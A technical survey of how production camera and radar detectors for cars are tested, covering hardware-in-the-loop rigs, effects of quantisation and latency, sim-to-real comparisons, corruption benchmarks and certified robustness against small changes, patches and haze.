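The detector in a car is rarely identical to the model that its developers trained. Before release, engineers usually shrink the network, round its weights and compile it for a chip that uses far less power than a workstation. The chip also runs other software, and the images come from a production camera. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the production computer, the production sensor or both to simulated surroundings to check whether the production version still detects objects, and in time. ISO 26262 explicitly recommends the method, according to *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems*. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, however, that the name does not specify which components are real.

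### The parts of a rig

Jabłoński, Iwaniec and Jabłoński (2021), in *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems*, describe a small rig for the Mobileye 6, a camera that drivers can add to an existing car. The vehicle computer under test sits inside the camera and detects lane markings, traffic signs and other road users. The rest of the rig surrounds it:

- **Scene generator.** The driving simulator CARLA draws the road from the camera's position.
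- **Sensor interface.** A monitor on an aluminium frame fills the camera's view. Its refresh rate is at least twice the camera's frame rate.
- **Simulated vehicle bus.** A car's control units exchange messages over a shared cable, the bus. The rig sends the camera the speed, turn signals and brake lights of an imaginary car, and the camera sends back its detections.
- **Real-time computer.** This controls the other parts and records every message with a timestamp. Windows can interrupt a program at any moment, so the team reserved two of the PC's twelve processor cores for a system that keeps to a fixed schedule.

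In an open-loop test, the rig plays a fixed sequence and engineers check the detections. The sequence can also come from real drives. HANSER automotive (2025) describes rigs that replay recorded sensor data and bus messages into a real control unit. Replay provides real images and can be repeated exactly, but the recording does not change if the control unit commands the car to brake.

In a closed loop, the steering and braking commands go to a mathematical model of the car. The model calculates the car's new position, and the scene generator draws the next image from there. Jabłoński and colleagues closed the loop with a simple lane-keeping program that steered the virtual car by the lane markings the camera detected. Only a closed loop can show whether a late detection ends in a collision. The rig must be fast, because any delay in drawing or displaying an image adds to the car's apparent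 reaction time.

The rig's clocks need checking too. Jabłoński and colleagues showed the camera two speed-limit signs in a loop for 30 minutes and timed 408 detections with two clocks. By the end, the clocks differed by about 31 milliseconds, nearly one frame at 30 frames a second. After the team corrected for this drift, the error stayed within the expected 3 milliseconds.

### Where the simulated scene enters

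An image sensor records only one colour at each pixel. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise and adjusts brightness and contrast before the detector receives the image. A rig can feed in the simulated scene before, between or after these steps:

| Entry point | Real components | Errors a test can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in front of the camera | Lens, image sensor, image processor, detector, computer | Poor exposure or focus settings, processing errors, lost frames, missed objects | Effects of real depth and of light brighter than the screen, such as low sun |
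| Raw data after the image sensor | Image processor, detector, computer | Processing errors, lost frames, missed objects | Faults in the lens and image sensor |
| Processed images | Detector, computer | Accuracy lost in conversion, slow detection | Faults anywhere in the camera or image processor |
| Object lists | Tracker, planner, computer | Late braking, poor handling of missing objects | All detector errors |

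Object lists are still useful for testing how the car responds to detector errors. An engineer can delete a pedestrian from the list for half a second and see whether the tracker keeps track of the person.

Rig makers offer several of these options. IPG Automotive's *Camera-in-the-Loop* puts a monitor or projector in front of the camera, and the company also sells equipment that feeds raw camera data directly to the control unit. In *TWICE Dataset*, Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues (2023) used both a screen and direct injection. The screen images were noticeably distorted, so the team had to recalibrate the camera, while the injected images had no distortion.

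Showing the camera a screen keeps the most hardware in the test, but the car may react to the screen for the wrong reason. In *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method*, Langer, Bauder and colleagues (2024) fixed a tablet in front of a Tesla Model 3's camera, played simulated night drives, and watched whether the car switched off its high beam. With two of the three tablets, it did so for an oncoming car, a car ahead and a crossing car. Plain white, red, green and blue pictures had the same effect, so these reactions alone don't show that the Tesla detected the simulated vehicles. In every run for which the team analysed the bus data, the Tesla recorded ambient light as the reason.

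Two Volkswagens behaved differently. The ID.3 dimmed one segment of its beam in all 28 runs with an oncoming car and didn't react in any of the 32 runs with the other two scenes. This is better evidence of recognition, although the team could not verify with this method that the car dimmed the correct segment. The T-Cross prompted the driver to clean the windscreen, and the team had to abandon the test. A screen test therefore needs control images without any object, and testers should read the detector's output as well as watch the car.

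### Simulated radar echoes

Testing a radar requires radio echoes instead of pictures. A radar target simulator receives the sensor's signal, delays it, shifts its frequency and sends it back. The delay determines the simulated object's apparent distance. For an object 30 metres away, the echo must arrive 200 nanoseconds after the radar transmits, which is the time the signal would take to travel 30 metres each way. The frequency shift determines the object's apparent speed, and is about 5.1 kHz for a 77 GHz radar and an object approaching at 10 metres per second. Novicki Neto and colleagues mounted the radar in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves, to keep echoes from the room from interfering. Some rigs also move the antennas around the radar to change the object's apparent direction.

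This arrangement tests the radar's antennas and signal processing. It does not reproduce a whole street, where railings and parked cars also return echoes and a walking person's limbs move at different speeds from the body. The radar echo must also be synchronised with the camera picture. If the echo lags by 50 milliseconds, the radar and camera positions for the same pedestrian will differ by 0.7 metres when the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and engineers may blame the car's software for a fault in the rig.

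A rig can bypass the radar, as it can the camera. NVIDIA describes a simulator that calculates radar detections and encodes them in the real sensor's communication format. The vehicle computer handles them as usual, but the test can't reveal faults in the radar itself.

### What changes between training and release

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces these with less precise ones, often 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. Engineers choose a range for each group of numbers and divide it into equal steps. With a range from −4 to 4, each step is about 0.03, and a value of 5 becomes 4. A wider range cuts off fewer large values but makes the steps coarser. Engineers commonly choose the ranges for the network's intermediate results by running sample images through the network, a process called calibration.

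The method of setting the ranges for 8-bit rounding can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026), an 8-bit image classifier on one NVIDIA chip was 94% accurate with manually chosen ranges and 75% accurate with a common automatic method. Accuracy was 95% when the developers included the rounding in training.

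In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) traced a similar loss in a detector to its last layer. They ran speed-sign detectors on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. In one detector, the box measurements and the confidence scores shared a single 8-bit range. Because the box measurements were much larger numbers, the steps between values were too coarse for the scores, and the next possible score above 0.50 was 0.62. The mAP fell by 5.6 points, and the share of signs that the system recognised at 90% precision fell by 10.3 points. The team avoided this by keeping the final outputs at 16 bits. Another detector, whose outputs always stay within a small range, lost almost nothing at 8 bits.

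Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Park and colleagues removed 60% of a detector's parameters and retrained the rest. On images from a camera not used in training, the system recognised 95.3% of signs, down from 95.5% before pruning. Two versions with similar averages can still miss different signs, so testers should compare them sign by sign.

The same quantised model can give different answers on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran an 8-bit image classifier with fixed ranges on several processors and compared its answers for 1,000 images. All 1,000 answers agreed when two processors used the same integer routines, but only 958 to 965 agreed when the routines differed, because the processors round intermediate results differently. The 32-bit version agreed on all 1,000 images wherever Shin measured it.

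The changed answers largely cancelled out, so accuracy stayed about the same and measuring it would not have revealed the problem. Many of the changes were probably between similar classes with nearly equal scores, and a detector with only one class may change its answers less often. But if a change of chip made the detector miss one more pedestrian in 1,000, that increase alone would be ten times the miss rate of 1 in 10,000 derived for stop signs.

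Shin also found a much larger failure on a Qualcomm chip, whose software ignored the ranges supplied with the model. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, although the model compiled and ran without an error message. Qualcomm's conversion tool produced a working version. Engineers would notice such a failure as soon as they ran labelled images through the chip, but no test on a workstation could reveal it.

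The image processor may also change between development and release. Manufacturers can tune it to make pictures look good to people, which may not help a detector. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents a test bed that uses about $70 of hardware and saves each image before and after processing. Engineers can change one setting at a time and see how the detections change.

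### Latency in metres of travel

Park and colleagues' pruned detector takes 2.06 milliseconds per image on the fastest part of the chip, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 3 centimetres. Processing the whole frame takes 9.73 milliseconds, because the software also has to resize the image, decode and filter the boxes, read the speed on the sign and copy data between processors. Timing the detector alone would therefore understate the processing time by a factor of nearly five.

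The wait for images is longer still. Suppose that a pedestrian detector has the same processing time, the camera takes 30 images a second, and the tracker reports a person only after three detections. If the pedestrian becomes visible just after the camera has taken an image, the delays are:

| Stage | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 33 ms | 0.46 m |
| Wait for two more images | 67 ms | 0.93 m |
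| Process the third image | 10 ms | 0.14 m |
| Total | 110 ms | 1.5 m |

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian is exactly 12 metres away when first visible, and the car travels 1.5 metres during the delay before braking, it hits the person at about 18 km/h. This calculation leaves out the time the camera takes to expose and transmit the image and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

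If the computer is still busy when a new frame arrives, the software may drop it. Each dropped frame in this example adds another 0.46 metres of travel. The 9.73 milliseconds is a median, so it doesn't show how often a frame takes much longer. Engineers need to measure the slowest times over many hours, with the chip hot and the vehicle's other software running.

A low frame rate has a larger effect. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test bench that triggers the emergency brake when a camera detects a person. The delay depended strongly on whether the camera software processed two or five frames a second. In the example above, five frames a second would increase the total delay to 610 milliseconds, during which the vehicle would travel 8.5 metres.

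Workstation timings are a poor guide to a detector's speed on production hardware. Shin found that quantisation made a classifier 2.1 times faster on a Jetson's main processor but 1.8 times slower on a desktop processor, which lacks a suitable instruction for 8-bit arithmetic. On another chip, a detector's speed depended mainly on transferring 2.8 megabytes of raw output per image, so using more of the chip's cores didn't help.

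### Comparing rigs with real driving

Researchers in Ingolstadt, Germany, have compared real and simulated camera tests for several years. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms* (2020), Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues built the same scene on a proving ground and in two simulators, then ran a production detector on videos of the scene in daylight, at night, in fog and in rain.

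In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Reway, Drechsler and colleagues tested a network on a related task, marking the pixels of road that are free to drive on. They placed a car on an indoor track, facing a cyclist dummy and an oncoming dummy car, and they dimmed the lights for night and produced fog with 20 metres of visibility. They compared the results with those from a virtual camera in a simulated copy of the scene. The share of free pixels that the network found differed between the two by 5.9% in daylight, 8.6% at night and 335% in fog.

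The fog figure is puzzling because it exceeds 100%. Reway and colleagues report that the network found no free road at all in some simulated frames, which suggests that the simulated result was too low, but a result below the real value can differ from it by at most 100% of that value. They may have divided by the simulated result instead, in which case the network found about 4.4 times as much free road in the real fog. Either way, the simulated fog was a poor substitute for real fog.

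They consider the daylight and night results valid, but their example frames give reason for doubt. In both conditions, the network detected the cyclist dummy on the track but missed the simulated cyclist. A cyclist covers few pixels, so missing one hardly affects the average.

TWICE added the real sensors to the comparison. Novicki Neto and colleagues recorded 135 drives on a proving ground by day, at night, in artificial rain and in snow, then reproduced the drives in 154 laboratory runs with the same models of camera, radar and vehicle computer. In a later study, apparently of the same recordings, Reway calculated a single measure of the gap between real and simulated detection results. The simulated results were mostly worse, so the rig tended to understate the detector's performance. Results with the screen were consistently closer to the real ones than those with injected images, perhaps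 because the real lens and image sensor added their usual blur and noise. Reway concludes that daytime tests may move to the laboratory, but that tests in bad weather still need real drives unless the weather models improve.

These results provide little evidence about braking for pedestrians. Only 19 of the 135 real drives included a pedestrian, and one of those 19 was in snow. In all 19, the pedestrian walked away from a stationary car. Novicki Neto and colleagues also adjusted some of the reference boxes after comparing them with the output of a YOLO detector, so similar detectors may score higher than they should.

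### What practitioners do and distrust

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about testing automated driving systems. Eight described a mixture of tests with simulated and real components. They use software simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for dangerous situations, and hardware for evidence about component failures, communication delays or sensor effects. They don't follow a fixed sequence, and may return to simulation after a software change.

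Many of the practitioners distrust simulated perception. They accept a simple simulator for planning and control, but find it costly or difficult to reproduce shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour. One senior engineer reported that models may behave differently after they are converted from PyTorch, a common training framework, to run on the vehicle's computer. Companies respond with integration work and methods such as quantisation and pruning, then repeat the simulation tests. Shin's results suggest that they should run the repeated tests on the vehicle's chip, because the detector's outputs may differ on a workstation.

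The sample is small, and Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts. They also relied on what people told them and did not inspect the companies' tests. Their findings show which problems practitioners encounter, but not how common those problems are in the industry.

One of the nine testers described critical failures that occur occasionally and don't recur under the same conditions, and none of the nine knew a good general solution. A rig can at least repeat the same scene day and night. If a fault appears on average once in 100 hours, engineers need about 300 hours without it to be 95% confident that a repair has made it rarer. A rig with real hardware can't run faster than real time, so 300 hours of testing takes one rig twelve and a half days, or ten rigs 30 hours.

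## Tests and proofs against fog, blur and small input changes

With a rig that replays a scene exactly, engineers can add fog, defocus the lens or alter a few pixels, then check whether the detector still finds a pedestrian in the scene. A deliberate change like this is called a perturbation. A test tries some of the perturbations in a set and a proof covers all of them, so the value of either depends on which perturbations the set contains.

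### Four sets of changed images

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, separate two weaknesses of the networks used in driving. A network that lacks generalisation does badly in conditions missing from its training data, such as an unusual kind of weather. One that lacks robustness does worse when its input is perturbed, especially when an attacker has designed the perturbation. Testers examine these weaknesses with four kinds of change:

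| Kind of change | Images in the set | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Everything cameras record in real rain, fog, snow or darkness | Nothing, but nobody can list the set, so testers only have samples |
| Synthetic corruption | Images that a formula makes from a clean one, at a few strengths | Whatever the formula ignores, such as drops on the windscreen |
| Norm-bounded change | Every image within a stated distance of the original | Larger changes, including almost all weather |
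| Patch | Every image in which arbitrary pixels replace one region of limited size | Changes elsewhere in the image |

A norm measures the distance between two images. Software stores an image as a list of brightness values, three per pixel, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

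An L2 bound can sound larger than it is. A 640 by 480 color image has 921,600 values, the square root of which is 960. A certificate discussed below has an L2 bound of 0.36. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each value by 0.36/960, or about 0.0004, which is about a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Haze that shifts a typical value by 0.15 has an L2 size of 144, 400 times as large.

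### A corruption test for detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) established the usual method for testing detectors on synthetic corruptions. It uses 15 corruptions from an earlier test for image classifiers, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each has five severity levels, so every test image appears in 75 altered versions. Developers may not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a detector handles disturbances it has not seen. They can use four other corruptions during development.

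The main score is the detector's average precision, averaged over all 75 versions. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance:

| Detector and images | Clean | Corrupted | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC (general photographs) | 80.5% | 48.6% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO (general photographs) | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, COCO | 50.6% | 32.7% | 65% |
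| Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33% |

The detectors did worst on the street scenes, which Michaelis and colleagues link to the many small objects in them. But the rows are not fully comparable. The PASCAL VOC score accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the others average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a box that blur has made slightly inaccurate lowers those scores more. The detectors also date from 2019, and a developer would have to repeat the test on the detector going into the car.

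For a safety case, the confidence threshold matters more than the IoU threshold. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose fog lowers every score in the invented five-pedestrian example by 0.25. The order stays the same, so average precision remains 0.68. At the vehicle's fixed threshold of 0.5, however, the detector no longer reports pedestrian C, and recall falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Testers should therefore set the threshold on clean images, as will be done for the car, and report recall at that threshold for each severity level.

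The relative score can also be higher for the worse detector. On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN kept 52% of its clean score after one kind of training and 47% after another, but the second version scored higher on both clean images (36.3% against 28.5%) and corrupted ones (17.2% against 14.7%). A detector that detects nothing in fog at any severity loses only one fifteenth of the possible score.

A severity level is a setting in a formula, so an engineer can't tell from "fog, level 3" where the ODD should end. *Foggy Cityscapes*, another dataset in the study, is more useful here because it defines its artificial fog by how quickly light fades with distance. Its three densities correspond to visibilities of roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres, at which Faster R-CNN scored 30.2%, 25.1% and 18.7%. A developer could use scores like these to set a visibility limit, provided the artificial fog affects the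 detector as real fog does.

### Artificial and real weather

Michaelis and colleagues offer evidence that synthetic results carry over to real conditions. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on "stylised" images in which textures from paintings replaced the original ones, and on both together. They then compared the three versions on artificial corruptions and on real driving images from a collection called BDD100k:

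| Training images | 15 corruptions | Densest artificial fog | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 18.7% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 21.5% |
| Stylised | 14.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 18.7% | 16.8% |
| Both | 17.2% | 26.2% | 28.0% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

Training on both kinds of image gave the best score in every column. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the score on synthetic corruptions by 41%, but the scores in real rain, snow and darkness by only 1% to 5%. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on synthetic and natural disturbances is connected, but the size of these gains supports a weaker conclusion.

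The middle row shows that a synthetic score can be a poor guide to choosing a detector. The version trained only on stylised images beat the ordinary one on artificial corruptions and fog but was clearly worse in all three real conditions. The comparison is not exact, because the artificial columns use detectors trained on Cityscapes and the real columns use detectors trained on BDD100k. Even so, a developer with only the first two columns would have picked the training method that did worse in real conditions.

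The real conditions were also mild. Many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, which explains why the ordinary detector scored almost the same in rain (27.6%) as in clear weather (27.8%). None of the columns contains real fog. Reway, Drechsler and colleagues compared real and simulated fog on an indoor track, and the simulated fog was a poor substitute.

### Searching for the worst case

Unlike a corruption test, an attack searches a set of images for the one that is worst for the detector. With access to the network's weights, a program can calculate how each pixel affects the detector's error, change the image slightly to increase that error, and repeat until the image reaches the allowed distance from the original. The altered image may cause the detector to miss a pedestrian, report one that isn't there or mislabel an object.

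The size of an image change alone is a poor predictor of how much it harms a detector. In the corruption test, changes that altered the pixels more tended to do slightly less damage (a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the change and the relative score). Fog and brightness affect the whole image but leave local patterns intact, while one kind of noise alters only a few pixels and is very harmful. A small norm-bounded set therefore leaves out some changes that do little damage, such as extra brightness, and may include dangerous ones.

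In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) try to design a detector that is less sensitive to small input changes. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does, measured here with the L2 norm. A network built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz. They rebuilt most of the SSD detector from such layers and trained it on adversarial examples. Against attacks not used in training, it scored up to 15 mAP points higher than an ordinary SSD trained on adversarial examples.

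This evidence comes from attacks, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The layers that calculate the box coordinates also lack such a limit, because nobody knows how well limited networks can predict coordinates. Certified defences would rule out every attack in a given set, but Lébé and colleagues describe them as still at an early stage for object detection.

### Why detectors are harder to certify than classifiers

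A classifier gives one label per image, so a certificate only has to guarantee that this label is the same for every image in the set, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. In a 1-Lipschitz classifier, the scores can provide this guarantee directly. If the top class scores 3.0 and the next one 2.0, an input change smaller than 0.5 moves each score by less than 0.5, so the top class stays the same.

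Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes a vote. Shifting the original image slightly changes the range of noisy copies only slightly, so a clear majority can't disappear at once. *Position* (2025) gives the radius within which the winner is certain:

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious lower estimate of the winner's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the centre. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

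A detector's outputs are hard to combine by vote. Each output is a list of boxes whose length and order may differ from one noisy copy of the image to the next, so the software must first match the boxes across copies. Box coordinates are also numbers rather than labels. If half the copies produce a box around one pedestrian and half around another, averaging the coordinates gives a box around the gap between them.

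Deleting duplicates creates another difficulty. Suppose two overlapping candidate boxes for the same pedestrian score 0.81 and 0.80, so the software keeps the first and deletes the second. A tiny input change that reverses their order moves the final box from one position to the other, even though every number inside the network has barely changed. The confidence threshold causes similar jumps. If the threshold is 0.5, a drop in score from 0.501 to 0.499 removes the box.

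### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, produced what they believed was the first certified defence for object detectors. They treat the whole detector as a black box, including the deletion of duplicates, and take the median of each box coordinate over many noisy copies. A few extreme values hardly affect a median. For any change with an L2 size below ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the values already measured:

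lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the ratio ε/σ is 1.44 and the percentiles are 7.5% and 92.5%. Chiang and colleagues run the detector on 2,000 noisy copies and sort the resulting values. The 150th and 1,850th values estimate these percentiles, but the software uses about the 100th and 1,900th so that each bound holds with 99.999% confidence.

Suppose this gives the following bounds for the pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels:

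| Edge | True position | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 96 | 104 |
| Right | 140 | 136 | 144 |
| Top | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Bottom | 150 | 145 | 155 |

Each of the four edges has two extreme positions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 extreme boxes. The worst case is the box with the lowest IoU, which here is the smallest one. It is 32 by 90 pixels and covers 2,880 of the true box's 4,000 pixels, so its IoU is 0.72 and the detection is certified at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the side edges could move by 10 pixels and the top and bottom edges by 12, the smallest box would have an IoU of 0.38 and the detection would not be certified. The label counts as a fifth coordinate, and its two bounds must be identical.

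To match boxes between noisy copies, the software groups the boxes by label and by cell in a three-by-three grid, then sorts each group by position. It fills missing entries with infinity, so a lone pedestrian whom the detector misses in more than about 5% of the copies gets no certificate.

The method greatly reduces accuracy. On COCO, the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 fell from 48.7% to 31.9% even without an attack, and its certified average precision was 4.2%. Two other detectors started with higher scores, but their certified average precision was below 2%. Without a program to remove most of the noise before detection, the best certified result was 0.4%.

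Some of the gap may be due to the proof rather than the detector. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues infer that their bound is probably loose. However, the attack used only 20 steps and estimated each direction from five random samples, so its result is an optimistic estimate of robustness. The certified score of 4.2% is a guaranteed minimum.

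Running the detector 2,000 times per image also makes the method too slow to use in a moving car. Even the pruned sign detector that Park and colleagues tested, which takes 2.06 milliseconds per image, would need 4.1 seconds to process the copies one after another. A car at 50 km/h would travel 57 metres in that time.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and certifies classifiers nearly ten times faster. The study did not test detectors, but if they gained the same speedup, the car would still travel almost six metres during certification.

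*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a substitute that approximates the robustness certificate with less computation, and limits how often the substitute wrongly approves an input. That limit is an average over inputs, so an assessor would also need the rate of wrong approvals for important groups, such as pedestrians at dusk.

### Bounding the overlap of boxes

Another approach tracks the range of possible values through the network instead of using random samples, so its guarantee doesn't depend on chance. Each pixel becomes an interval, such as 0.40 to 0.42, and every layer turns input intervals into output intervals. The final intervals contain every output the network could produce from pixel values in the starting intervals.

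Simple interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If *x* lies between 0.40 and 0.42, then *x* − *x* is zero, but the interval rule gives −0.02 to 0.02. Such errors build up over many layers. More advanced tools track how intermediate values depend on the input, which takes longer but gives narrower bounds.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, add a step that converts bounds on a box's edges into bounds on its IoU with the true box. Applying interval rules to the IoU formula is again too pessimistic. In the pedestrian example, the overlap could be as small as 2,880 pixels and the predicted box as large as 5,280. Combining these gives 2,880 / (4,000 + 5,280 − 2,880) = 0.45, which fails the test, although no single box has both properties. They avoid this by showing that IoU rises whenever an edge moves closer to its true position.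 The minimum therefore occurs at one of the extreme boxes, which gives the correct value of 0.72.

They tested the method on a small network that finds a runway in synthetic aerial images. The table shows the share of boxes that kept an IoU of at least 0.5 for every change in the set, using the better of two ways to bound the network:

| Largest change | Simple IoU bound | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
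| Noise, 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The exact bound makes a large difference and adds almost no computing time, because most of the time goes to following the values through the network. But the image changes it covers are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one of 256 brightness levels is 0.0039, so a noise limit of 0.0008 is a fifth of a level. An ordinary image file with 256 levels can't store any image in that set except the original. The brightness limit of 0.008 is about two levels, far less than the effect of a passing cloud.

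The network was also much simpler than a vehicle's detector. Every image contained exactly one runway, and the network returned only the four coordinates of its box, so there were no duplicate boxes to remove. Cohen and colleagues leave duplicate suppression and YOLO models to future work. The network was least stable when the aircraft was far away, probably because an error of a few pixels is a larger share of a small box, and distant pedestrians would pose the same problem.

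### How far the proof tools have come

An annual competition shows how large a network the tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. Within a time limit, each tool had to prove a property or find an input that violates it. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

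One of the competition's benchmarks uses a much smaller version of a YOLO detector. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes its input as an image of 52 by 52 pixels. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 has about 770 times as many pixels. The network outputs five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, and a tool has to prove that at least one of these 845 boxes still predicts the right object with enough confidence. The proof covers the network's raw output, before the software removes duplicate boxes.

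The 2026 competition also changed its rules because of rounding. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. The organisers now check counterexamples in a fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. Up to 42 of 1,000 answers from Shin's 8-bit classifier changed between processors, so a proof about the 32-bit network on a workstation doesn't automatically apply to the version in the car.

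### Certified detection despite a patch

For an attacker with a printer, small changes to every pixel are unrealistic, but a sticker is easy. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, consider one patch of limited size that can contain any pixels and is meant to hide an object. Their defence works with an ordinary detector:

1. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
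2. For each line, it blacks out first one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked images.
3. It runs the detector on these and on the original image.
4. It drops any box from a masked image that largely repeats a box from the original, merges the remaining ones, and adds them to the original's boxes.

If a mask covers the entire patch, the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in the rest of that image. To certify an object, the tester checks that for every allowed patch position, some mask covers the patch and leaves enough of the object visible for the detector to find it. In step 4, an attacker could still cause the software to drop the resulting box by planting a misleading one in the original image. But the software drops a box only if another covers more than 60% of it, so part of the object always stays covered. If a masked image yields a box around half a pedestrian,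 at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the pedestrian remains inside some final box.

With a square patch covering 1% of the image, the detector YOLOR gave these results on PASCAL VOC, at a setting where it finds 80% of objects without an attack:

| Position of the patch | Objects certified |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% |
| On the object | 18.0% |

Average precision on clean images falls slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%. Certification is weakest when the patch is on the object itself, as an attacker's sticker on a stop sign would be. In a test on 200 images with two half-size patches, the certified share for patches on the object was 5.1%. An object may remain uncertified even when no patch could hide it.

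These figures count an object as found if a box with the right label covers any part of it. That may be enough to trigger braking, but a box around one shoulder could give the planner a badly wrong position for a pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues also tested a stricter version that requires an IoU of 0.5 and certified about half the objects against a distant patch.

Limiting a patch to a share of the image doesn't suit distant objects either. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the image is 144 pixels wide and could completely cover the pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels. For road signs, a better threat model would limit the patch to a share of the sign.

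The defence runs the detector 121 times per image, far fewer than median smoothing needs. On one chip, at 2.06 milliseconds per run, this would take about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres. Xiang and colleagues estimate 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, and suggest applying the defence to only some frames.

### Haze as a bounded change

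The sets in the previous proofs contain either tiny changes or arbitrary patches. DeepCert, the tool behind the haze test of the stop-sign detector, uses a set that looks more like weather. Paterson and colleagues write its mixture of each pixel *x* and a haze colour *C* as:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × *x* + ε × *C*

The haze level ε runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the image is a single solid colour. Haze can change pixel values greatly, but ε is the only variable. DeepCert can test a level of haze, then repeatedly halve the remaining range to find where the label changes. This is fast but can miss a failure at a lower level, for example if a classifier is right at 0.5 but wrong at 0.3.

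DeepCert can use a solver to check every haze level ε up to a set limit. The solver takes the network's calculations as equations, together with the haze formula, and searches for a level at which another label scores at least as high as the correct one. If it proves that no such level exists, the network keeps the correct label for all haze up to the limit.

Paterson and colleagues ran the solver on 30 images with each of two small classifiers. It found the same limit as the tests in every case, so the tests, which are faster, had missed nothing on those images. The haze curve that Hawkins cites for the stop-sign detector comes from DeepCert's tests, because its proofs did not include the larger model 3B.

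The proofs also show why the choice of set matters: an engineer who compares classifiers only by the L∞ norm may choose the one that tolerates less haze. For one sign, the first classifier tolerated an L∞ change of 0.002 and the second 0.006, but the first tolerated haze up to 0.62 and the second only up to 0.53.

### From a certified set to the road

A developer who uses a certificate to argue that a detector is safe on the road has to show that the certified set includes the images the camera will record. DeepCert applies haze of the same strength across the whole image, which is reasonable for a close-up of one sign but not for a street scene with objects at different distances. In the densest artificial fog above, an object 20 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 20%. These correspond to haze levels of 0.33 and 0.80 in the same picture, which uniform haze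 can't reproduce. Real fog also produces a glow around headlights and leaves droplets on the lens.

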